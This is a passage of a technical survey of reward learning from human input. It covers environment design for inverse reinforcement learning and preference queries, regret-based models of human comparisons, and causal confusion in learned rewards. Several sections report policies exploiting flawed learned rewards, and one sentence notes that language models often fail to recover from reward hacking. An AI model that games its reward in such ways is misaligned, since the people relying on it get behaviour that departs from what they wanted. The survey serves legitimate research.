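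Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already explained why more environments help. Some ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards, exists in every environment but is mostly harmless. The rest arises because the learner has watched the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can set the dynamics freely can remove all of this second kind of ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of environments. If the learner must choose from a fixed list, choosing greedily is close to the best it can do. Both results assume that the agent behaves optimally, and people often don't.

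### Edge cases for an engineer

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) starts from the same trial-and-error process as Alice's, but its program looks for situations that would make an engineer revise the reward. The engineer writes a complete reward function for each situation the program proposes. As in inverse reward design, the program infers a distribution over the true weights from the reward functions written so far. It then samples candidate situations and proposes the one with the highest information gain.

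The engineer can write a reward function that works in every situation so far, or one for the new situation alone. The second option follows *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which treats each separately written reward function as independent evidence about the true one. According to He and Dragan, this option was less of a burden on designers in that work.

They tested the program on a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane, with other cars and traffic cones in varying positions. They compared the situations it proposed with random ones and with the most crowded ones. With simulated engineers, the program's proposals led to lower regret than either alternative (p < 0.05). Crowding was a poor guide to difficulty. In one proposed situation, the current reward function made the car crash on a nearly empty road with only two other cars.

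Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, then wrote reward functions over four rounds. Cars using their final reward functions broke the fewest of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road, when the program had chosen the situations. In the situations that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car often broke none of the rules. In several, it only just missed another vehicle, so a search for rule violations would not have found them. The program looks for situations where plausible reward functions disagree, rather than for failures, but the current best guess often fails in those situations. All the other cars in these tests drove at a constant speed, though, so some of the near misses might not happen with drivers who react.

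### Demonstrations in chosen environments

In Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the human input is a demonstration, and the program decides where the expert gives it. For each available environment, the program finds the policy with the lowest expected regret, averaged over the reward functions it still considers plausible. It then picks the environment where even this policy does worst:

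max over environments of min over policies of E[regret].

In the route example, suppose the passenger who minds time and the one who minds energy are equally likely. In the flat town, the shortest trip suits both, so the expected regret is zero. In the hilly town, route X gives the second passenger a regret of 10 and the first none, for an average of 5. Route Y gives the first passenger a regret of 5 and the second none, for an average of 2.5. Route Y is therefore the best policy, and because its expected regret is higher than the flat town's zero, the program selects the hilly town for a demonstration. The rule also tends to avoid impossible tasks, because there is no regret in an environment where the expert's actions make no difference. If the maximum expected regret reaches zero, the average of the plausible reward functions leads to optimal behaviour in every environment on the program's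 list.

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared deliberately chosen environments with random ones and with a single fixed one. In four simulated tasks, each method received 50 demonstrations. They then used the learned reward to train a new policy in each of ten test environments not used in training. A score of 0 means the policy did no better than random actions, and 100 means it matched the expert.

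| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

For Hopper and HalfCheetah, variety alone explains the improvement, and the small lead of random environments is within the margin of error. Choosing environments carefully mattered much more in the maze and for Swimmer. In the maze, the expert reveals that there are other goals only when the nearest one is blocked, and random obstacles may not block it or may make the maze unsolvable. Swimmer is a doubtful case for learning rewards at all, because a program that only copied the expert's actions scored 130 there.

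### CRED: comparisons in invented environments

Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, brought the idea to comparisons of trajectories. Their method, CRED, uses the same linear reward function, logistic preference model and distribution over weights as the methods in the previous section. It constructs a query in four steps:

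1. Draw many weight lists from the current distribution and keep a few that point in very different directions.
2. In a candidate environment, train a policy for each of these lists and record the trajectory it produces.
3. Calculate the information gain for every pair of trajectories and keep the best pair.
4. Repeat this in other environments, then show the person the best pair found in any of them.

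The word "counterfactual" refers to the second step, which works out what the robot would do if each weight list were the true one. The fourth step needs an efficient search, because every candidate environment requires a new round of planning. CRED uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which gives a predicted information gain μ(θ) for an untried environment θ and an uncertainty σ(θ). It next tries the environment with the highest value of

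μ(θ) + κσ(θ),

where κ sets how strongly it favours environments it knows little about.

Suppose the program can raise a hill in the flat town. The direct route takes 10 minutes and 10 + h units of energy, where h depends on the height of the hill, and the flat route around it takes 20 minutes and 20 units. The two passengers have the same weights as before, (−0.8, −0.2) and (−0.2, −0.8). If h is below 12.5, both would go over the hill, so the two policies produce the same trip and comparing them reveals nothing. At h = 13 the passengers choose different routes, and the comparison provides 0.39 bits of information. At h = 20 it provides 0.98 bits, almost the maximum of 1. Above h = 50 both passengers would go around, so the comparison again reveals nothing.

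In a fixed environment, a program that shows only the best trajectory under each weight list can miss useful comparisons. While the $7 flight is available, for example, it may never ask Alice to compare the $6 and $8 flights. If CRED changes the environment by removing the $7 flight, the $6 flight is best when her red-eye penalty is below 2 and the $8 flight is best when it is above 2, so CRED could ask her to compare them.

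Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in two settings. In the first, a robot crossed a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. They trained CRED on one of four maps produced by GPT-4 and tested it on the other three. CRED could redesign the terrain during training, but 225 squares are too many for Bayesian optimisation, so a neural network first compressed the maps into a shorter list of numbers to search over.

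The second setting was a delivery route with features for distance, travel time and changes in elevation. The training network had 9 junctions and 12 streets, and the program could set all three properties of every street. The test used a real street map covering a 500-metre radius, where distances ranged up to 405, compared with 5 in training.

One baseline chose questions by information gain from randomly generated trajectories. The other, based on the method of Christiano and colleagues, followed the average of the current weights and took a random action a quarter of the time. Two ablations each used half of CRED. The table gives the average return lost in the test environments, as a percentage of the best possible return:

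| Method | Grid world | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Average-weights policy | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Average-weights policy, designed environments | 4.77 | 3.49 |
| Diverse weights, fixed environment | 4.54 | 1.72 |
| CRED | 0.70 | 0.01 |

In the grid world, neither half of CRED alone did better than random trajectories, but the two together cut the loss by 84 per cent. This makes sense because a new environment is informative only if the program shows what different preferences would lead to in it, and different preferences may lead to the same path unless the environment requires a trade-off. CRED's policies also picked the optimal action in 98 per cent of states, compared with 92 or 93 per cent for the others.

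The 97 per cent reduction in loss that Tung and colleagues report on the street map is much less impressive than it sounds. The loss fell from 0.33 to 0.01 per cent, so the best baseline had left almost no room for improvement. Only the grid-world gains were statistically significant. On the street map, each half of CRED alone did worse than both baselines, and Tung and colleagues don't explain why. The experiments also lacked a comparison with randomly varied environments, so they can't separate the benefit of searching for good environments from the benefit of having more than one.

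### The claim to be first

The 2017 method of Sadigh and colleagues already optimised the traffic situation together with the two drives, so Tung and colleagues' statement that previous research had not used environment design to improve the quality of queries is too broad. He and Dragan had cited the 2017 method in 2021 as an example of synthesising part of the environment. They also credited a 2019 method by Reddy and colleagues, which asks people for reward labels, with synthesising all of it.

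CRED can change more of the environment than the 2017 method, which could rearrange the traffic but could not add a hill to the flat town. But the experiments don't compare the two methods, so it is unclear how much this extra freedom helps.

### Follow-ups in 2026

The expanded paper, *CRED*, makes the narrower claim that existing methods typically generate queries in a single fixed environment. It describes its approach as an adaptation of the work by Kleine Buening and colleagues. It also adds the missing comparison with random environments, in which the random versions could try as many environments as CRED.

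The new tests involved landing a spacecraft in varying wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food over different road surfaces. CRED learned more accurate rewards than every random version except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. This was probably because they didn't have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features. These trajectories were also harder for people to judge.

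In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. CRED's learned rewards had a median correlation with the true ones of 0.97 in the table task and 0.78 in the delivery task, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. The difference in the table task was not statistically significant. People also rated CRED's questions higher for ease of choice, at 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5.

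The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that the true reward would be known. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned preference through invented environments, but not that their own preferences would stay the same across environments. Its accuracy measure is also weaker than the 2025 paper's, because it compares true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values instead of measuring the return lost on unseen maps.

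*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses environments for demonstrations, with a guarantee that CRED lacks. The program first cycles through the available environments, because judging which are informative requires a rough estimate of the reward. It then compares the information that a demonstration in each environment would add with the information it already has. Suppose it has 200 units of information about the sum of the weights on minutes and energy, but only 2 about their difference. Another demonstration in the flat town would add 2 units about the sum, an increase of 1 per cent, while one in the hills would add 1 unit about the difference, an increase of 50 per cent, so the program would choose the hills.

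With n rounds of demonstrations, the worst regret across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, including the 2024 method. For other environments, the theorem's bound includes an error term that more demonstrations cannot remove.

### What the designer still has to supply

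All these methods need a lot of computing. CRED plans a trajectory for every weight list in every environment it tries, so with ten lists and 20 environments it would have to solve 200 planning problems before asking a single question. He and Dragan's program is similarly demanding, and in the 2024 method for demonstrations, the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Active Inverse Reward Design* avoided this by computing all its trajectories before the first question, which was possible only because its environment never changed. Parallel computing should help, and Tung and colleagues suggest training one policy that adapts quickly to new weights.

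More computation won't help if the simulator can't produce the relevant situation. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development environments include everything the car will meet in use, and that obtaining realistic distributions of environments is an open problem. The designer who forgot to penalise lava would probably also leave it out of the simulator, and then no search would find it. A designer can at least list the common road surfaces for a delivery robot, but nobody can be sure that a list of situations for a car on public roads is complete.

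CRED also assumes that the program knows all the relevant features. In He and Dragan's method, a strange situation may help an engineer notice that a feature is missing. The engineer can then add it, and the program reinterprets all the earlier reward functions with it included. A missing feature is harder to discover through comparisons, because the person can only pick one of two trajectories.

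Finally, Tung and colleagues assume that the true reward function is the same in every environment, and they aim only to find weights that are correct under that assumption. Their simulated users met it by construction, but the passenger in the fog example would meet it only if the program had a feature for braking in fog. With that feature, choosing the environment becomes very useful, because the program can ask about driving with and without fog instead of waiting for fog to appear in the data.

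## What people judge when they compare: reward, regret or the situation

The 2017 method and CRED both assume that, apart from random errors, a person picks the trajectory with the higher return. But someone watching a five-second clip can usually see what is about to happen. Suppose one clip ends with a car racing towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping the wall with a scraped door. The first clip has the higher return because only the second car has lost any reward so far, yet few people would choose the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

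### The regret model

Write V(s) for the highest return still available from state s onwards. In an environment without chance, the regret of a clip A is

regret(A) = V(start) − [R(A) + V(end)].

This is the return lost by behaving as in the clip instead of optimally, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The preference model is logistic as before, but a lower regret now makes a clip more likely to win:

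P(A chosen over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))].

Suppose a van on a grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, five steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| Clip | Return | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (towards the goal) | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| B (away from the goal) | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

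The returns are equal, so the return model predicts that half of people choose A. The regret model predicts 98 per cent.

These clips start in the same state, as do the two drives in a query by Sadigh and colleagues, so V(start) cancels and the models differ only in how they treat the end state. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the clips usually start in different states, so V(start) matters too. For example, a van that goes from one step away to three steps away also has a return of −2 and a regret of 4. It finishes as close to the goal as the van in clip A, but it started from a better position and lost it.

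When outcomes depend on chance, the regret of a single step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas the return model would favour a clip in which it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

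### What 50 people chose

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with the score given in dollars. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick road, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. The participants drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of short clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

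The measure of fit was cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the actual answer. Guessing 50:50 has a loss of 0.69. On answers held out from fitting, the return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.57, so regret describes the answers better, but neither model predicts them well. Stronger evidence for regret is that when pairs had the same gap in return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more (p-value < 0.0001).

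The regret model also produced good driving from fewer answers. With large training sets, both models led to nearly optimal policies on the original grid. The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 other grids with the same true reward. The return model failed more often at some training set sizes, but the overall differences were not statistically significant (p > 0.2). So the study shows that people take the future into account, but it doesn't show that modelling this makes the learned reward transfer better.

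The regret model is also harder to use. V depends on the reward function, so a program has to estimate the best behaviour under every candidate reward. The model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which becomes less likely as the task gets harder. In simulations where the wrong model was used, fitting the regret model to answers based on return did worse than fitting the return model to answers based on regret.

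### An advantage function in place of a reward

Most programs still fit the return model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what such a program learns if people actually answer by regret. The program looks for a number for each state and action such that the clip with the higher total usually wins. When the answers follow regret, the numbers that fit are the optimal advantages,

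A*(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. In the van example, it is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both.

This mistake can be harmless in the training environment. If the program learns the advantages exactly, a policy that maximises their sum takes a best action in every state, so it is optimal under the true reward. Training can also be faster, because each advantage already includes the later consequences of the action. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the return model has worked so well despite describing people poorly.

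Those consequences may be different in another environment. Suppose a car can reach its destination in 10 minutes over a bridge or in 20 minutes by the ring road, and the passenger's true reward is −1 per minute. Turning onto the bridge has an advantage of 0, turning onto the ring road −10, and continuing along either road 0. Then roadworks slow the bridge route to 40 minutes. The true returns are now −40 for the bridge and −20 for the ring road, but the learned advantages still total 0 and −10, so the car takes the bridge and the passenger loses 20 minutes. The 2023 preprint of the paper gives better generalisation when the dynamics change as a reason to learn a reward function.

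Switching to the regret model doesn't necessarily solve this. If the reward function can assign any number to each state and action, the advantages are a possible reward function. Under that function, V is zero everywhere and every clip has the same regret as under the true reward, so comparisons in the training environment can't distinguish the two. Knox and colleagues' 2022 proof that comparisons based on regret identify the optimal policies applies only to the environment in which people made those comparisons.

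Restricting the features can break the tie. If the reward may depend only on minutes, the regret model has to explain the preference for the bridge by the time it saves. Answers from a second environment can also break the tie. Once people have also judged routes during the roadworks, a reward of −1 per minute explains both sets of answers, but the old advantages don't.

Restricting the features is less helpful if the program keeps the return model. Suppose a passenger gives a hard brake a weight of −0.6 and doesn't mind being close to a lorry. In training, some clips end just as the car closes in on a lorry, when a hard brake has become unavoidable. If the passenger judges by regret, they count the coming brake against those clips. The clips don't include the brake, so the program puts the penalty on closeness to lorries. If the car later joins a convoy whose vehicles slow down together,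 it will keep a distance the passenger doesn't want.

Longer clips should reduce the problem. If both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing depends on chance, the two models give identical predictions. In the 2022 simulations with error-free answers, the regret model's lead had disappeared by the time clips were 20 steps long. But longer clips take more time to watch and make it harder to work out which moment decided the answer.

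### When a constant matters

Even in the training environment, small errors in the learned advantages can cause problems if the agent influences when the task ends. A constant added to the reward for every step can't be detected from comparisons of equally long clips, and it is harmless as long as all trajectories last equally long. But if the van's learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, one step towards the goal and one step back total 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, so the van can collect reward forever by going back and forth without delivering anything.

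More generally, the agent's behavior depends on the highest total that the learned function gives to any loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting state. The agent avoids ending the task if that total is positive and tries to end it if the total is negative. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of the preprint's 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

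A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with the reward fixed at zero from then on. This gives the program a reference point, which can matter a lot. In the delivery data, when the researchers left out the clips that ended early, the return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. Knox and colleagues found that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task was common even when such clips were included.

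They also apply the regret interpretation to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, although that reply can affect all the later turns in the conversation. Ignoring those turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If it is an advantage, the labeller has already taken them into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply makes sense. As with the bridge, though, such a score would depend on how labellers expect users to respond, and might be wrong for users who respond differently.

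### Changing how people answer

A developer can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They showed people the return or regret of each clip, trained them to calculate one of the two, or merely reworded the question. Everyone learned the same reward values, so the aim was to change how people used those values, not what the values were. The table shows whether the answers moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group:

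| Intervention | People per group | Towards return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure for each clip | 39–43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to another game | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | slightly, not significant |

Showing people the figures is only a proof of concept, since a program that could calculate them would already know the reward. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgements by return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage judgements by regret.

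Regret training did not carry over to another game, with a spaceship and new reward values, possibly because of fatigue. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in return. Regret training also had less room for improvement, because the untrained control group already followed the regret model more closely than the return-trained group followed the return model.

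The wording of the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the delivery game with tunnels that led to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path they would prefer to start with. The researchers wanted this question to make people consider luck as well as the quality of the decisions, but the only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck.

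The groups were small, and the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants in the rewording experiment and 19 of 49 in the main training experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Some of the differences between these groups could therefore reflect who remained in each.

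A program that fits the return model to return-based answers is at least estimating a reward and not an advantage, which makes those answers look more attractive for use in new environments. But in the main training experiment, the return-trained group's answers led to comparatively poor learned rewards, even though they fitted the return model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what return-based answers leave undetermined. Most of the other interventions improved the learned rewards, but the tests used the same environment where people had answered.

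### Preferences that change with the traffic

All of this assumes that each person has one reward function. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) argue in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* that a driver's priorities depend on what other drivers have been doing. Someone stuck behind a slow car may become impatient and care more about speed and less about keeping a distance. As in the fog example, a program that assumes fixed weights would learn a compromise that might not fit the driver in either mood.

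A feature describing the present scene may not be enough to fix this. Two identical stretches of road can call for different driving if another car has just cut in before one of them. Basu and colleagues therefore learn a separate list of weights for each mood, together with a rule for switching between moods. With two moods, and no mood favoured in advance, the rule is

P(impatient next) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α·Φ(ξ))],

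where Φ(ξ) contains the features of the stretch just driven and α is another list of weights to learn. If α gives each hard brake a weight of 1 and everything else zero, one hard brake makes the passenger impatient with probability 0.73, and three do so with probability 0.95.

Earlier work had shown that separate pairwise comparisons can't recover a mixture of two reward functions, so Basu and colleagues link their questions. A person watches an opening clip that sets the mood, chooses between two ways of continuing, and then chooses again from where the preferred drive ended. In simulations where users did have two moods, the program recovered both lists of weights and, more slowly, the rule for switching between moods.

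The user study, which had ten real participants, gave the idea much less support. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* also reports its ratings. The two lists learned for each person were so similar that the average reward they gave differed by only 6 to 12 per cent, and ratings did not depend significantly on mood. Basu and colleagues suspect that their simulator wasn't realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated. That is plausible, but the case for changing moods still rests mainly on everyday experience.

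If people judge clips by regret, a fixed preference could also look like a changing one. Suppose a passenger is happy to stay behind a lorry on an empty road but wants to overtake it in heavy traffic. The passenger may have become impatient, or may expect the gap in the next lane to close. If the passenger is acting on that expectation, one reward function can work on both roads, provided that the program models what happens after the clip. If the passenger has become impatient, the program needs a second list of weights or a feature for the passenger's recent experience. Comparing complete trips would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the passenger would no longer have to guess what comes next, but a change of mood would still affect the choice.

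## Misleading correlations in the data, and rewards built to transfer

Even if people answer consistently and without mistakes, a program can learn the wrong explanation for their choices. If the robot in the preferred trajectory always picks up a larger, redder cube, size and colour explain the answers equally well. Such ambiguities are hard to find in a neural network, which may have dozens of inputs and can combine them in many ways. Tien, He and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) that learning can fail badly even with tens of thousands of error-free comparisons.

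### High accuracy and poor behaviour

The main experiment used three simulated tasks with known true rewards. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get behaviour of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They generated 324 trajectories this way, and a program used the true reward to choose the better one in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. The reward model was a small neural network whose inputs were sufficient to compute the true reward.

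On new pairs of trajectories, the network predicted 96.6 per cent of the answers correctly for Reacher, 97.6 per cent for Feeding and 92.8 per cent for Itch Scratching. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Policy trained on | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | learned reward | 45 | −43 | 10% |
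| Reacher | true reward | 3 | −6 | 83% |
| Feeding | learned reward | 277 | −27 | 60% |
| Feeding | true reward | 124 | 129 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | learned reward | 17 | −47 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | true reward | 10 | 248 | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so the fault was in the reward rather than in the reinforcement learning.

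In Feeding, most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let x be the distance in centimetres between the spoon and the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as |x| grows, but the network learned something closer to −x, which agrees with the true reward only in front of the face. Ten centimetres past the mouth, −x is +10 while the correct reward is −10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

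The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward. If speeds in the training data only go up to 5, this adds at most 0.05 and hardly affects any prediction. But an arm spinning at 500 gets 5 at every step, which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

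The comparisons were drawn from only 324 trajectories, so the data were less varied than the number of comparisons makes them look. If the reward had been linear, the feature difference of every pair would have been a combination of the same 323 differences. Increasing the number of trajectories from 40 to 324 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent in Feeding, but only from 4 to 10 per cent in Reacher and from 0 to 1 per cent in Itch Scratching.

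For HalfCheetah, the running robot, by contrast, the reward learned from 52,326 comparisons scored the good policy above the bad one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

### Irrelevant inputs, noise and larger networks

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these irrelevant inputs improved performance drastically, and the more of them remained, the worse performance got. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward does depend on.

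Missing inputs can be just as harmful. When the researchers hid the inputs about the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. A reward learned with those inputs visible led to 97 per cent success in the same experiment. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time even with the food inputs hidden, so the robot could do the task without them, but the reward network needed them to learn what mattered.

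Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching for another reason. To earn the scratching reward, the arm has to touch the right spot, move far enough from its previous point of contact and not press too hard. The network had all the measurements it needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them. Adding a single input that showed whether the robot had scratched greatly improved performance.

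The policies also became much worse when a few of the answers were wrong. In one test, the simulated person answered fewer than 3 per cent of the comparisons wrongly, and these errors followed the logistic preference model that the network's training assumes. Accuracy on new pairs was still at least as high as with error-free answers. Adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the policies worse still.

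A larger network did not reliably help either. To see why, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, the distance that ignores potential shaping. They measured it over the behaviour in the training data, and again over the behaviour that appeared when a policy trained on the reward:

| Comparison | Reward model | Distance on training behaviour | Distance on policy's behaviour |
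|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Network size | larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Answers (Feeding) | error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Answers (Feeding) | noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both comparisons, the model that was closer to the true reward on the training data was further from it where the policy went.

### Why the accuracy test missed it

The researchers took the held-out pairs from 60 new trajectories, generated like the training trajectories by mixing expert and random actions. Neither set included an arm spinning as fast as it could, so the test could only show that the network had learned to tell expert behaviour from clumsier versions of it. McKinney and colleagues later argued for retraining a policy as a test, which would have exposed all three failures.

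Evidence from language models supports this explanation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the benchmark's prompts and replies differ from those in policy training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested this and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved the language model trained with it. Accuracy on examples from the prompts used in policy training predicted this improvement much better.

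Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a second network classified the behaviour as unlike the training data. This made things worse, because the policy could exploit errors in that network too. They also tried adding new comparisons over 50 rounds. In each round, they added comparisons of ten trajectories from the latest policy, then continued training the reward model and the policy, but the policies still did badly.

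That result suggests that fresh comparisons are not enough to correct a learned reward, but it comes from a preliminary experiment. Each round also continued training the existing policy, and Wolf and colleagues found that language models trained this way often failed to recover from earlier reward hacking.

### A benchmark for reward confusion

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for a remedy for misleading correlations that works with a fixed collection of trajectories. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid worlds with three kinds of misleading cue. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Good trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water correlates with success. An agent rewarded for still water can earn that reward by stopping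 anywhere, without reaching the goal.

The other cues are position and colour. In training, the goal is usually in one place or the key is usually yellow, but at test time the goal can be elsewhere and the key can be any colour. The correlation holds in about 90 per cent of the training environments, so the data contain some counterexamples. Chen and colleagues also limited low-return trajectories to a tenth of the data, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences and are therefore rare.

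Their method, IMPEC, builds a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the new trajectory whose place in the list would provide the most information about the reward network, then finds that place by asking for comparisons. If the list has 30 trajectories, repeatedly comparing the new one with the middle of the remaining range finds its place in about five questions. Starting near the place the network predicts can often reduce that number. IMPEC then adds a preference between the new trajectory and every other one in the list.

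Most of those added preferences contain no strictly new information, because any reward function that scores A above B and B above C must score A above C. They may still help a network that has not yet fitted the data well. In a test with 25 runs per version, IMPEC failed twice with the added preferences and three times without them. With the ranking also removed, it failed six times, as often as ordinary learning from random pairs. Even the difference between two failures and six could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

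The table shows the average true return over five runs. On each task, every method had the same number of answers, which was 600 for Go to Door and Lava with a moving goal, and 300 for the other four tasks.

| Task | Random pairs | Volume removal | Information gain | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 9.8 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
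| Lava, moving goal | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Go to Door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

IMPEC had the highest average on every task except Go to Door, where no method worked. Its lead over choosing pairs at random was clear only for Lava with a moving goal (p = 0.01). For the first three tasks, the p-values were between 0.08 and 0.10. Choosing pairs by information gain or volume removal gave no reliable improvement.

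Ordinary learning became as consistent as IMPEC once it had 1,500 random pairs. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, counting only the 150 pairs that IMPEC starts with. But IMPEC also used 150 answers to build its list, so ordinary learning used five times as many answers from a person. Extra data can help because the correlations are imperfect.

IMPEC is also sensitive to mistakes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a new trajectory is better than all 30 in the ranked list, but in its first comparison it is wrongly judged worse than the 15th. Even if every later answer is correct, it ends up just below the 15th, and 15 of the 30 preferences involving it are wrong.

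### Asking for reasons

If two explanations fit all the answers, the program needs more information to choose between them, and the person can supply it by giving reasons for their answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReCouPLe, which collects a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

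A fixed language model turns the reason into a list of numbers c and the description of the task into another list t. A trainable network, the encoder, turns each trajectory into a list z of the same length, and the trajectory's reward is z·t. ReCouPLe splits z into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

z_reason = (z·c / c·c) c

z_rest = z − z_reason.

Training then adjusts the encoder so that z_reason·t alone explains the person's choice. The strict version of the method also pushes z_rest·t to be equal for the two trajectories. The looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder does.

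Suppose the two numbers in z stand for size and colour, with c = (1, 0) for "larger" and t = (0.8, 0.6). The person prefers trajectory A, with z = (2, 1), to trajectory B, with z = (1, 0). Ordinary training would explain the preference by the whole gap in reward, 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. ReCouPLe explains it by only the 0.8 that comes from size and trains the encoder to shrink the other 0.6, which comes from colour.

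Nobody labels the numbers in z, so the encoder has to learn what "larger" looks like. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, the encoder could use the "larger" axis to represent redness and still fit the data perfectly. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick or pull it, and blue when the robot had to place or push it. The reason for the preference was the same in every task, so colour alone could not explain the comparisons.

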